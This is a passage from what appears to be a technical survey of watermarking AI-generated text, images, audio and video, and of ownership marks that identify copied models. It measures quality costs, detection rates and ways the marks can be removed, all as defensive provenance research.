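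SynthID-Text has the same problem to a lesser extent. TextSeal randomly picks one of two keys for each token, using the second with probability α (unrelated to the tracer's weight) and the first otherwise. At α = 0, the answers never vary. At α = 0.5, they vary the most, but the detector can't identify which key produced a given token and has to combine the scores for both, which weakens the signal. Sander and colleagues used α = 0.1 by default.

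The TextSeal team measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences two answers to the same prompt share. TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of variety they tried, whereas Dathathri and colleagues had found SynthID-Text better than the Gumbel rule with one key. Each team found its own method better, but they used different models and detectors, so the ranking remains uncertain. Experiments with one answer per prompt can't measure this loss of variety.

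### Ratings and preferences for ordinary prose

The largest test of a text mark took place on Google's Gemini, where Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher for the marked model and their thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the same study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

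Sander and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five languages, with 6,000 pairs of answers and three raters for each pair. Neither answer won in 79 percent of the pairs, and the marked answer won 50.9 percent of the rest. Because the comparison might have been too small to find a difference, they also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, meaning that the gap in wins was below 5 percent of all pairs. The versions passed this test overall and in every language except Arabic, where they narrowly failed.

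Google and Meta ran these tests on their own marks. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) independently tested the distortion-free form of the public version of SynthID-Text. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated a marked and an unmarked answer from the same random seed, then a second unmarked answer from a different seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much ordinary answers differ by chance.

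The limits for calling the marked and unmarked versions equivalent were set before any text was generated. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another model, could change by at most 5 percent, and a judge model had to prefer the marked answer between 45 and 55 percent of the time. For ordinary prose, the mark changed perplexity by −0.3 percent on both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller change than the 1.5 percent caused by a new seed on Llama. The judge preferred the marked answers 50.1 and 51.5 percent of the time.

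The mark was also weak in this setting. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39 percent of marked passages with 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent of those with 400. They used the simple average of the g-values, and a trained detector might detect more. Still, their results show only that a mark of this strength is harmless, not that a reliably detectable one would be.

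### Programs that no longer run

Nemecek and colleagues also had the models write programs for 364 problems, ten times each, and ran the programs against reference tests. Gemma's programs passed 61.8 percent of the time with the mark and 61.4 percent without it. Llama's passed 60.7 percent of the time with the mark and 63.8 percent without it. Llama's drop of 3.1 points was statistically significant, and its confidence interval extended just past the five-point limit, so the Llama code failed the equivalence test. Detection on code was close to chance for both models. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark.

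TextSeal's benchmarks show a similar loss on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where the score fell from 97.0 to 93.3 percent at a temperature of 0.6 and from 98.2 to 94.5 percent at 1.0. This loss is not visible in the average over all 12 benchmarks. Sander and colleagues found that every program that failed only with the mark used the type name List without importing it. They call this a minor formatting omission. The algorithms were correct, but a program without the import line stops with an error.

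It is odd to see the same fault repeatedly with a mark that leaves average probabilities unchanged. A likely explanation is that most answers to such problems begin the same way, so with one key the software uses the same keyed numbers at the first line of code in many problems. If those numbers favour starting with the function rather than the import line, the model will tend to omit the import in many programs. Another key might do the reverse. This would also fit Sander and colleagues' finding, from repeated runs on some of the benchmarks, that changing the key or the seed moved the scores about as much as adding the mark did.

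This is a practical problem for a provider, which may keep one key for months, so that its users get that key's effects on the text rather than the average across keys. The provider could test several keys before release and discard those that do badly on common openings.

Marks that bias the probabilities need a different remedy, which is to mark only high-entropy tokens. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work in which applying such a mark to every token made more programs fail, and restricting it to high-entropy tokens recovered most of the loss. Gloaguen and colleagues tested an adapted green list on diffusion language models and found a small average loss across benchmarks. The loss was largest in tests of general knowledge, short programs and school mathematics, where many steps have one right token.

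None of these experiments covers tool calls, in which a model writes a command for another program to carry out. File names, dates and identifiers in a command have to be exact, so we expect the losses to resemble those for code, but that needs its own test.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage because they score only the final letter. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, had models answer 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams and explain their reasoning. They set each mark to the lowest strength that let them detect at least 99 percent of marked answers at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked for invented or misused terms, contradictions and similar faults, without being told which answers had a mark.

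The table shows the results for Phi-4-14B, one of the two models that the marks affected most on these questions. The last column is the share of answers with the right letter but at least one fault in the explanation.

| Mark | Accuracy (%) | Right letter, faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 11.4 |
| DipMark (distortion-free) | 80.5 | 15.0 |
| Gumbel rule | 78.9 | 17.9 |
| Green list | 80.7 | 20.9 |
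| SynthID-Text (distorting version) | 78.2 | 26.3 |

With the green list, accuracy fell by less than a point, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning nearly doubled. Across the models, the faults included "plutonium channels" for potassium channels and the non-existent drug "pentaprazole" for pantoprazole. A spelling checker might catch the invented drug name but would miss "plutonium" because it is a real word. A physician who examined 650 of the answers agreed well with the judging model about invented terms but only moderately about misused ones, so the counts of misused terms are less certain.

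These results are consistent with those for ordinary prose. Rieff and colleagues found that text marked with SynthID-Text matched the unmarked model's quality until detection exceeded about 90 percent. Detection of Nemecek and colleagues' mark was far below that level. To raise detection from 90 to 99 percent, a provider has to use a stronger mark or wait for longer passages, and waiting looks like the better choice in medicine.

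The damage also varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B kept its accuracy under every mark, but OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model of the same size, lost 17.4 points under the green list. As with detection, a provider therefore has to measure quality again for each new model, even one trained for the task.

### Marking the answer but not the reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, which users usually don't see, before they answer. An early mistake in this reasoning can affect everything after it. Rieff and colleagues applied the green list to four such models. Marking both the reasoning and the answer at δ = 5 made the output 36 to 69 percent longer, because the models kept returning to points they had already settled. When only the answer was marked, the reasoning was unaffected and the answers were as good as without a mark.

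TextSeal's tests show a hint of the same effect. On the 6,000 multilingual questions, the marked model used an average of 240 reasoning tokens and the unmarked one 207. Sander and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the marked model's reasoning was longer in all five languages, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Longer reasoning takes more computing time even if the answer is no worse.

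*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mark called ReasonMark for models of this kind. ReasonMark leaves the reasoning unmarked and picks out the words that mattered most in it. The boost each green token gets in the answer then depends on how close its meaning is to those words. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-32B. AIME is a set of hard competition problems, GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and the "fixed green list" uses the same green tokens at every step.

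| Mark | Perplexity | AIME (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.55 | 70.03 | 94.01 |
| Green list | 12.15 | 69.23 | 92.98 |
| Fixed green list | 10.66 | 56.02 | 93.88 |
| SynthID-Text | 12.69 | 52.34 | 90.53 |
| ReasonMark | 10.31 | 69.86 | 93.96 |

ReasonMark barely reduced performance in mathematics. Much of the benefit may come from leaving the reasoning unmarked, since Rieff and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary green list. The SynthID-Text figures look odd. A distortion-free version shouldn't raise perplexity by a fifth, and Nemecek and colleagues measured no increase, so the increase probably comes from the configuration or another part of the set-up.

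### Refusals and unsafe answers

Whether a model refuses a request often depends on the first few words of its reply, so a mark can change the model's safety behaviour without making the text less fluent. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested the green list and the Gumbel rule with harmful requests and with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

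The marks had opposite effects on different models. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more requests of every kind. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percent under the green list and 43.5 percent under the Gumbel rule. Under the same two marks, Qwen2-7B refused 7.0 and 9.1 percent fewer harmless requests and gave 1.2 and 3.9 percent more unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also gave more unsafe answers, but their refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. A provider that measured only unsafe answers would have concluded that the mark made Phi-3-Mini safer.

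The Gumbel rule had the larger effect on refusals, which is surprising because it is distortion-free for single tokens. Verma and colleagues suggest that restricting the randomness changes the path of the whole response. The explanation may be the same as for the missing import line. If the same tokens come before the first word of every response, a fixed key favours the same first words every time, and one of them may be the start of an apology. A different key could then lower the refusal rate as much as this one raised it.

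TextSeal reports refusal rates of 0.7 percent with the mark and 0.6 percent without it. The test used ordinary questions, which the model almost never refuses, so it provides little evidence of how the mark affects refusals of borderline requests.

Verma and colleagues largely restored the original behaviour by generating two to four marked answers and using a separate model to select the best. This multiplies the computation needed for each response. It also requires answers that differ, so they first had to add randomness to the Gumbel rule.

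### Why perplexity and ratings miss task errors

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that a scoring model gives to the t-th token. Suppose the mark changes one digit in a 300-token answer, replacing a digit that had a probability of 95 percent with one that had 5 percent. The sum changes by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, but it is divided by 300, so perplexity rises by only 1 percent. An answer could contain four such errors and stay within a limit of 5 percent.

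Perplexity and accuracy can give very different pictures of the damage a mark does, as they did on Qwen3-32B. The fixed green list raised perplexity by 1 percent and lowered the AIME score by 14 points, while the ordinary green list raised perplexity by 15 percent and lowered the score by less than one point. Rieff and colleagues found that perplexity rose steadily with the strength of the mark on every model but didn't track accuracy or faults in the reasoning. Verma and colleagues found that choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity was no better than choosing at random.

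Users' ratings also don't reflect errors that users fail to notice. People often ask a model about something they don't know, so they can't tell when a drug name is made up, and they may rate a program before running it. Collecting 20 million responses makes chance differences very small, but it doesn't solve this problem.

### Anthropic's claim about quality

Anthropic says that its mark has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs. It cites internal tests, which found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and Google's two studies of SynthID-Text. Outside evidence supports this claim for ordinary prose if Claude uses a distortion-free configuration. Claude appears to use one, since Anthropic says the mark changes only the source of the randomness.

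The claim is less well supported for code. Anthropic says the mark isn't applied where a different term would break the program. But the sampling software has access only to probabilities, which don't show which token would break the program. If the model gives a wrong symbol a 5 percent chance, a distortion-free mark will select it about as often as ordinary sampling would, and more often with some keys in some contexts. Losses of three or four points on some code tests are small, but large enough that the effect should be measured before anyone calls it negligible.

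Nobody outside Anthropic can yet measure how Claude's text mark affects the quality of its answers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that users can't turn the mark off, so they have no unmarked answers to compare, and that Anthropic hasn't said how strong the mark is or whether it stops below some level of entropy. Since their study, Anthropic has opened a private preview of its detector to independent researchers, among others. The preview helps with testing detection, but testing quality would still require matched answers from the same Claude model with the mark on and off, which a provider can produce by changing one setting.

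### A measurement protocol

A provider could measure the cost of a text mark as follows.

1. Before generating anything, decide how large a loss would matter for each kind of task. Five points may be acceptable for casual questions but not for dosages.
2. Collect prompts that cover what users do, including code, calculations, tool calls, several languages and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
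3. For each prompt, generate a marked answer, an unmarked answer with the same settings and seed, and an unmarked answer with a different seed. Repeat the marked answers with several keys.
4. Score the tasks themselves. Run the programs, check the numbers and have experts examine some of the explanations. Count refusals of harmless requests separately from unsafe answers. Perplexity and blind preferences can be added as measures of fluency.
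5. Use enough answers. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a fall from 62 to 59 percent, a provider needs roughly 4,000 independent answers with the mark and as many without it. Matched prompts can reduce this number.
6. Generate several answers to some of the prompts and compare their variety with the mark on and off.
7. Set the detector's threshold on unmarked answers at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1 percent, separately for each passage length. Report the detection rate at each length, with prose and code apart.
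8. Repeat all this at several strengths and choose the weakest one that meets the detection target. If that strength costs too much on some task, leave the reasoning or the low-entropy tokens unmarked, or require a longer passage before reporting a result.

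## Marking generated images, video and audio

A mark in text can use only a few hundred word choices, and for many of them only one word is suitable. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and most of them can change slightly without anyone noticing, so an image has much more room for a mark.

Most current image generators start with random noise. A network removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's prompt. To save computation, it usually works on a compressed version of the picture, and an image decoder then turns the result into pixels. A provider can put a mark in the finished picture, the decoder or the starting noise.

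### Changing the finished picture

Google's SynthID marks pictures after the generator has finished. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two networks that learn together: an encoder that adds a faint pattern and a detector that looks for it. (Researchers usually call the detector a decoder, but it is separate from the generator's image decoder.) Each round of training has four steps:

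1. The encoder f takes a picture x and returns a marked version, f(x).
2. The software applies a random edit τ, such as compression or cropping, to both versions.
3. The detector g judges whether each edited version has a mark.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's errors.

In symbols, the two networks minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

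Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong judgement, and d measures the visible difference between the two pictures. A higher limit ε lets the encoder add a stronger pattern, which survives harsher edits but is easier to see.

A common measure of visible change is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared difference)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a typical pixel value changes by about 2.5 levels at 40 dB and about 8 at 30 dB.

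PSNR doesn't depend on where in a picture the changes are, but a pattern that is invisible in grass may be obvious in a clear sky. Gowal and colleagues therefore relied mainly on human raters, whom they asked to look for flaws. For each of several marks, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. Two rival marks did well on the automatic measures, but raters found flaws in many of the pictures that carried them. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws.

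They also tested detection on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures detected with each edit at its strongest and thresholds set for an average false positive rate of 0.1 percent. WAM and VideoSeal 1.0 are recent marks from Meta, and StegaStamp is an academic method from 2020.

| Edit | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
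| Compression and other loss of quality | 99.99 | 99.4 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Cropping, rotation and other spatial edits | 99.97 | 76.0 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Several edits together | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

All four marks survive compression, so the results for spatial edits and combined edits are more useful to a provider comparing them. StegaStamp also had the most visible flaws of the marks tested, which shows that a stronger pattern doesn't help much against edits that the detector can't handle. Google ran this comparison on its own product and chose the edits, so outside researchers need to confirm the size of its lead.

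Some pictures are hard to mark invisibly at any strength. Gowal and colleagues list flat-coloured logos, slow gradients, pixel art and black-and-white photographs as examples. A provider can leave the worst cases unmarked, and can then mark the other images more strongly.

### Retraining the image decoder

If the marking step is separate from the model, users can skip it once the provider releases the model. In the original open release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, they could do this by disabling one line of code. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the mark into the image decoder, so that every picture the decoder produces carries a fixed 48-bit signature.

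They first trained an encoder and an extractor to hide and read 48-bit messages, with random edits in between. They then discarded the encoder, chose a signature and retrained the image decoder to minimise

L = L_m + λL_i

L_m grows when the extractor misreads bits of the signature. L_i measures the visible difference between the pictures that the original and retrained decoders make from the same compressed input. Lowering λ strengthens the mark because visible differences then count for less. Retraining took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 pictures.

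The marked pictures had a PSNR of about 30 dB, which is low for a watermark, but people could hardly see the changes because the decoder had learned to put most of them in textured areas and leave plain backgrounds alone. The mark also hardly changed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a reference set. The FID was 19.6 with the mark and 19.9 without it, and lower is better.

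To test a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits and compares them with the signature. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance. If its bits behave like fair coin tosses, fewer than one unmarked picture in a million will match 41 or more, so 41 can serve as the threshold. The extractor read 95 percent of the bits correctly after a crop that kept only a tenth of the picture, and 88 percent after JPEG compression at quality 50. Since 88 percent is about 42 bits, only just above the threshold, many compressed pictures will fall just short of it.

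The extractor's training largely determines which edits the signature survives. In a smaller test, an extractor trained without JPEG compression read 50 percent of the bits correctly after compression, no better than guessing, while one trained with it read 90 percent. Both read every bit correctly after cropping.

Fernandez and colleagues detected 84 percent of the heavily cropped pictures at a false positive rate of one in a billion. They calculated this rate from the coin-toss assumption after adjusting the extractor to make its bits less biased and less correlated. Gowal and colleagues consider such calculated rates misleading and prefer to measure false positives on large sets of real pictures. However, thousands of pictures are too few to measure a rate of one in a billion.

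Researchers are still developing this approach. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes marks learned on the compressed version of an image. A provider can then train either the generator or its image decoder to produce marked images directly.

### Hiding a pattern in the starting noise

A provider can also mark an image by choosing the starting noise, without changing the networks or the finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with a pattern of concentric rings.

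They used the Fourier transform, which describes an array as a sum of waves from broad to fine. Their software draws ordinary random noise, computes its Fourier transform F and overwrites the broadest waves with values from the key:

F(noise)ᵢ = kᵢ inside a circle of radius r, and a random value elsewhere

All the values on one ring are the same, so rotating a picture, which also rotates its Fourier transform, leaves the rings unchanged. The software turns the marked transform back into noise, and the generator makes a picture from that noise as usual.

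To check a picture, the provider runs the generator backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise that the generator removed, and the software puts it back. This works without the original prompt. The detector compares the recovered noise with the key:

distance = average of |kᵢ − F(recovered noise)ᵢ| inside the circle

A small distance suggests a mark. A circle with a larger radius r makes the mark easier to detect but makes the noise less like the random noise that the generator learned from. Wen and colleagues used a radius of 10 in their main tests.

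PSNR can't be used here because there is no unmarked original of the same picture. With the rings, FID on Stable Diffusion 2 rose slightly, from 25.3 to 25.9. Wen and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random marked picture as more likely to be marked than a random unmarked one. It was 0.999 after strong JPEG compression, 0.961 after cropping and rescaling, and 0.975 on average over unedited pictures and six kinds of edit. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected only 69 percent of the marked pictures. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms.

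Later methods store a message in the noise. Gaussian Shading (2024) encrypts the message with the key and uses the result to set the sign of each noise value. Averaged over keys and messages, the noise is distributed exactly as it would be without the message. But a user with a fixed message always gets the same pattern of signs. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, point out that this makes the user's pictures less varied and that FID doesn't detect the loss. Distortion-free text marks have the same problem when many people ask the same question.

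In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) mark images with a code that looks random to anyone without the key, even across many images. They could store 512 bits in the mark and still read them after ordinary attempts to remove it.

### Compression and cropping in 2026

Running a generator backwards is slow, and edits to the picture introduce errors that grow with each step. *FARI* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual 50 backward steps with one. The researchers generated pictures from known noise, edited them and trained a small add-on to the network to minimise the squared difference between the true and estimated noise. Training took about 20 minutes. The provider switches the add-on off when generating, so it doesn't affect the pictures.

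On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the single step raised detection of Tree-Ring marks after JPEG compression from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, at an estimated false positive rate of 0.1 percent. After an edit that added visible grain, detection rose from 72.6 to 97.9 percent. Both the old and new methods detected the marks in every cropped picture.

Gesny and Giboulot reached a very different conclusion about cropping. They used newer generators and tested Gaussian Shading, Gunn and colleagues' code and a method of their own. None of the three survived a 50 percent crop. The researchers also measured the average squared difference between the original and recovered noise:

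| Generator | No edit | JPEG, quality 50 | Central 50% crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.94 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 0.35 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Qwen | 0.34 | 1.09 | 2.09 |

Two unrelated arrays of standard noise would differ by 2 on this measure, so the noise recovered with Sana and Qwen after the crop is almost unrelated to the original. Compression preserves more of the pattern than cropping does, and a detector can make up for the errors if each bit of the message is spread over many noise values.

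The kind of crop may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues group their crop with edits that remove content, which suggests the rest of the picture stayed in place. When people crop a photograph on a phone, the remaining part usually changes position and size, so the recovered noise no longer lines up with the key. Tree-Ring's rings should tolerate this better than a pattern of signs, but Gesny and Giboulot didn't test the rings. Until somebody tests them on current generators, a provider shouldn't count on a noise mark to survive ordinary cropping.

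### Video and audio

SynthID marks each frame of a video and marks the soundtrack separately (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Google's Gemini app can therefore report, for example, a mark in the sound from the tenth to the twentieth second and none in the frames. This is useful when somebody has added a synthetic voice to real footage.

For sound, the encoder changes the waveform. Marking video or audio causes less delay than marking a picture. Gowal and colleagues note that the encoder can mark the first part while the generator is still producing the rest, whereas a picture has to be finished first.

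*AudioNoisePrints* (2026) presents a noise mark for speech generators that turn noise into sound step by step. Traces of the starting noise remain in the finished recording, so a detector can compare the noise directly with the recording's spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. This check doesn't require running the generator backwards, but a trained detector is more robust.

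### Choosing a mark

| Mark | Change to the pipeline | Cost in quality | After the weights are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the finished file | An extra step after generation | Small changes to every file | Lost if users skip the step |
| In the image decoder | A short retraining of the decoder | Small changes to every picture | Stays until users retrain or replace the decoder |
| In the starting noise | Control of the noise and the sampling method | Possible loss of variety | Lost if users draw their own noise |

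Google chose to mark finished files because one encoder can serve all its generators, including future ones. With a separate mark for every generator, it would have to run many detectors on each file. It also expects to check files far more often than it generates them, so reducing the detector's compute matters more than reducing the encoder's. The extra step slows generation, and Gowal and colleagues aim to keep the added time below 10 percent.

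A noise mark suits a provider that runs one generator on its own servers and doesn't want to alter finished pictures. The provider needs a sampling method that adds no new randomness between steps, so that it can run the generator backwards. It also has to test for loss of variety, which Gowal and colleagues consider extremely difficult.

For a provider that publishes its weights, the image decoder is the best of these places to put the mark, but it gives limited protection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *DNA* that related open models often share the same image decoder or use compatible ones. If an unmarked version is already available, a user can probably swap it in without any model training.

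### SynthID in use

Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025, according to Rijo. A year later, it reported over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 the total was 180 billion, about 18 times the May 2025 figure. Part of the growth comes from other companies that have adopted SynthID, which include OpenAI, Nvidia, the South Korean company Kakao and the speech company ElevenLabs.

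On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced the public release of a detector that had been open only to selected testers for more than a year. Anyone can now upload a picture, video or recording to check it for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple will follow.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google doesn't allow bulk queries to the detector. This makes attacks harder, because somebody with unlimited queries could change a marked picture a little at a time until the detector stopped reporting the mark. The detector also can't recognise pictures from generators that don't use SynthID, so a negative result doesn't show that a person made the file.

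## Making a mark survive when a model is copied or released

The green list, the Gumbel rule and SynthID-Text all add their mark in the software that picks each token, so they work only while the provider controls that software. Someone who downloads or steals the model's weights can run them with an ordinary sampler, and the text will have no mark.

A rival can also copy a model without seeing its weights. In model extraction, the rival sends the model many inputs, records the answers and trains a new network on them. With language models, people usually call this distillation. The new network may have a different design and shares none of the original's weights, so a mark can pass to it only through the answers.

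### Secret pictures with prearranged answers

An early way to recognise a stolen classifier was to train it to give odd answers to particular pictures. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave each of 100 abstract pictures, called the trigger set, a random label such as "automobile". They added two of these pictures to every batch of ordinary training pictures until the network had memorised all 100 labels.

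To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 trigger pictures and counts how many get the prearranged answer. An unrelated model with ten classes should match about 10 by chance, and an unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7. If its guesses are independent, such a model has a less than 1 in 10²³ chance of matching at least 50. The triggers hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures, which went from 93.4 to 93.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6 to 66.5 percent on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in about 1,000 classes.

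A dishonest claimant could run somebody else's model on 100 random pictures, write down the answers and present them as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment to the trigger set before any dispute. The commitment hides the set until the owner reveals it and prevents the owner from changing it. Once the set is revealed, anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to answer those pictures differently. To guard against this, the owner can show the set only to a trusted judge, use a new set for each dispute, or give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others without revealing the pictures.

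Adi and colleagues also continued to train the marked networks on ordinary pictures for as long as the original training. Networks that had learned the triggers from the start kept nearly all of them, but those that had learned them only after ordinary training lost many when the researchers replaced the output layer and retrained everything. The researchers also retrained two networks for a different set of photographs. The network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave 72 percent of the prearranged answers, and the one first trained on CIFAR-100 gave 62 percent. To check this, they had to restore the original output layer, which an owner can't do with a suspect model behind an online service.

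### Wrong answers to a few of the rival's own queries

A trigger set of abstract pictures does little against extraction, because a rival who wants to copy a road-sign classifier sends it road signs and never receives the prearranged answers. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a program that sits between the classifier and its customers and turns a small share of their queries into triggers by answering them wrongly. A rival who trains a copy on all the answers also trains it on the wrong ones, which a large network tends to memorise.

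For each query, DAWN does the following:

1. It puts the picture and a secret key through a hash function, which returns 256 bits.
2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and alters the answer if the number is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the chosen rate of wrong answers.
3. To alter an answer, it uses the other 128 bits to shuffle the highest class probabilities, so that a wrong class comes first.

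With DAWN, the same picture always gets the same answer, whoever sends it. The owner records which answers DAWN has altered for each customer and uses this record as the trigger set for any copy the customer trains.

Szyller and colleagues altered fewer than 0.5 percent of answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.5 percentage points. Honest customers also receive altered answers, because DAWN treats all customers alike. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a car maker that submits 10,000 images of road signs gets about 50 deliberately wrong labels, and some of those signs may be stop signs. That rate is probably acceptable for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but it is too high for a road-sign classifier.

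A judge tests a suspect model by submitting the recorded pictures. The model counts as a copy if the share of altered answers it fails to repeat is below a tolerance e, which can be high when there are many classes. With 256 classes and 70 recorded pictures, Szyller and colleagues could set e at 0.8, so a copy had to repeat only about 14 of the 70 altered answers. An unrelated model that guessed at random would do so with a probability below 2⁻⁶⁴.

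In tests of DAWN, most copies repeated nearly all the altered answers. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) gives the results for PRADA, an extraction attack that uses few real pictures. The copy of a traffic-sign classifier repeated 98.2 percent of the altered answers and had an accuracy of 61.4 percent, compared with 61.0 percent for a copy made without DAWN. The copy of a handwritten-digit classifier repeated all of them, but its accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 95 percent without DAWN, so the wrong answers may have damaged that copy as well as marking it.

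A rival's best strategy would be to find and discard the wrong answers. A tiny change to a picture gives a new hash, so the rival can submit two nearly identical pictures and discard both if the labels differ. Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse description of the picture, taken from the middle of the network, so that both versions get the same hash, but their training experiments used the exact picture. They also assume that the rival has no idea what the right answer is, although a rival with another decent classifier could discard every answer on which the two classifiers disagree.

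The memorised errors also concern particular pictures, so most of them probably won't pass into a second copy trained on the first copy's answers to new pictures.

### Triggers that share features with the main task

An owner who won't give customers wrong answers needs triggers that a copy will learn from correct answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied in *DeepTracer* why ordinary triggers don't pass into a copy. They marked a network using abstract pictures as triggers and compared the neurons that responded to these with those that responded to ordinary pictures. The two groups were largely separate, so the answers to ordinary queries revealed little about the triggers.

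Jia and colleagues had tried to merge the two groups in 2021 with entangled watermarks, a method that trains the network to represent triggers and ordinary pictures of the target class similarly. When Yang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, even the marked network gave the prearranged answer to only 19 percent of its triggers.

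DeepTracer builds its triggers from ordinary pictures. The owner groups the classes into four clusters according to their average features and picks the class nearest the centre of each. The owner then shrinks one picture from each of the four classes and combines them in a collage of the usual size. A trigger for the road-sign classifier might combine a stop sign, a speed limit, a no-entry sign and a roadworks sign. Every collage gets the same target label, the one that an unmarked network considers least likely. The owner trains the network to minimise

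L = L_task + λ₁L_trigger + λ₂L_coupling

The first term penalises wrong labels on ordinary pictures, and the second does the same for collages. The coupling term pulls together the outputs for pictures with the same label and pushes apart those for pictures with different labels, so the outputs for collages end up among those for ordinary pictures of the target class. The owner then makes a practice copy by extraction and keeps, for later tests, 2,000 collages that work on both the marked network and the practice copy but not on an unmarked network.

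In the table, the rival used Knockoff, an attack that queries the classifier with public pictures, and saw only the labels it returned. The last two columns show the share of triggers for which a copy gave the prearranged answer. The abstract triggers are the kind used by Adi and colleagues.

| Pictures | Accuracy without mark (%) | Accuracy with DeepTracer (%) | Accuracy of the DeepTracer copy (%) | DeepTracer triggers (%) | Abstract triggers (%) |
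|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.55 | 91.49 | 64.57 | 100.00 | 18.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 85.59 | 67.01 | 74.70 | 25.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.67 | 50.72 | 34.18 | 100.00 | 1.08 |

DeepTracer reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and its triggers passed into the copies far more often than abstract ones did. Abstract triggers still partly survived on CIFAR-10, where their 25 percent rate was well above the 10 percent expected by chance. When the rival received full probabilities instead of labels, the DeepTracer rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.8 percent.

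Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that starts from a few of the owner's training pictures and one that generates its own. When the attacks used only the model's labels, the trigger rate was between 31.5 and 100 percent across the three datasets. Some of these copies were barely usable. For example, the CIFAR-10 copy made from generated pictures gave 97 percent of the prearranged answers but classified only 17 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Nobody would sell such a copy, so the Knockoff results are a better guide to what an owner would face.

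The mark could still be verified after the copies were trained further, as long as they remained useful. Rounding the weights of the CIFAR-10 copy to four bits lowered its accuracy from 76 to 70 percent but left its trigger rate above 99 percent. Rounding to three bits stopped the copy from working.

Yang and colleagues call a model a copy when its trigger rate exceeds 20 percent. Unmarked networks scored 0 percent, but Yang and colleagues had already removed the collages that fooled an unmarked network. Before that selection, the rate was 0.07 percent, which is also very low. The 20 percent threshold is harder to convert into a probability than a count of Adi and colleagues' random labels, because all the collages have the same target label. An independently trained model that tends to put collages in that class could therefore match many at once. An owner should test the collages on many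 independently trained models before accusing anyone.

### A small random change to a language model's weights

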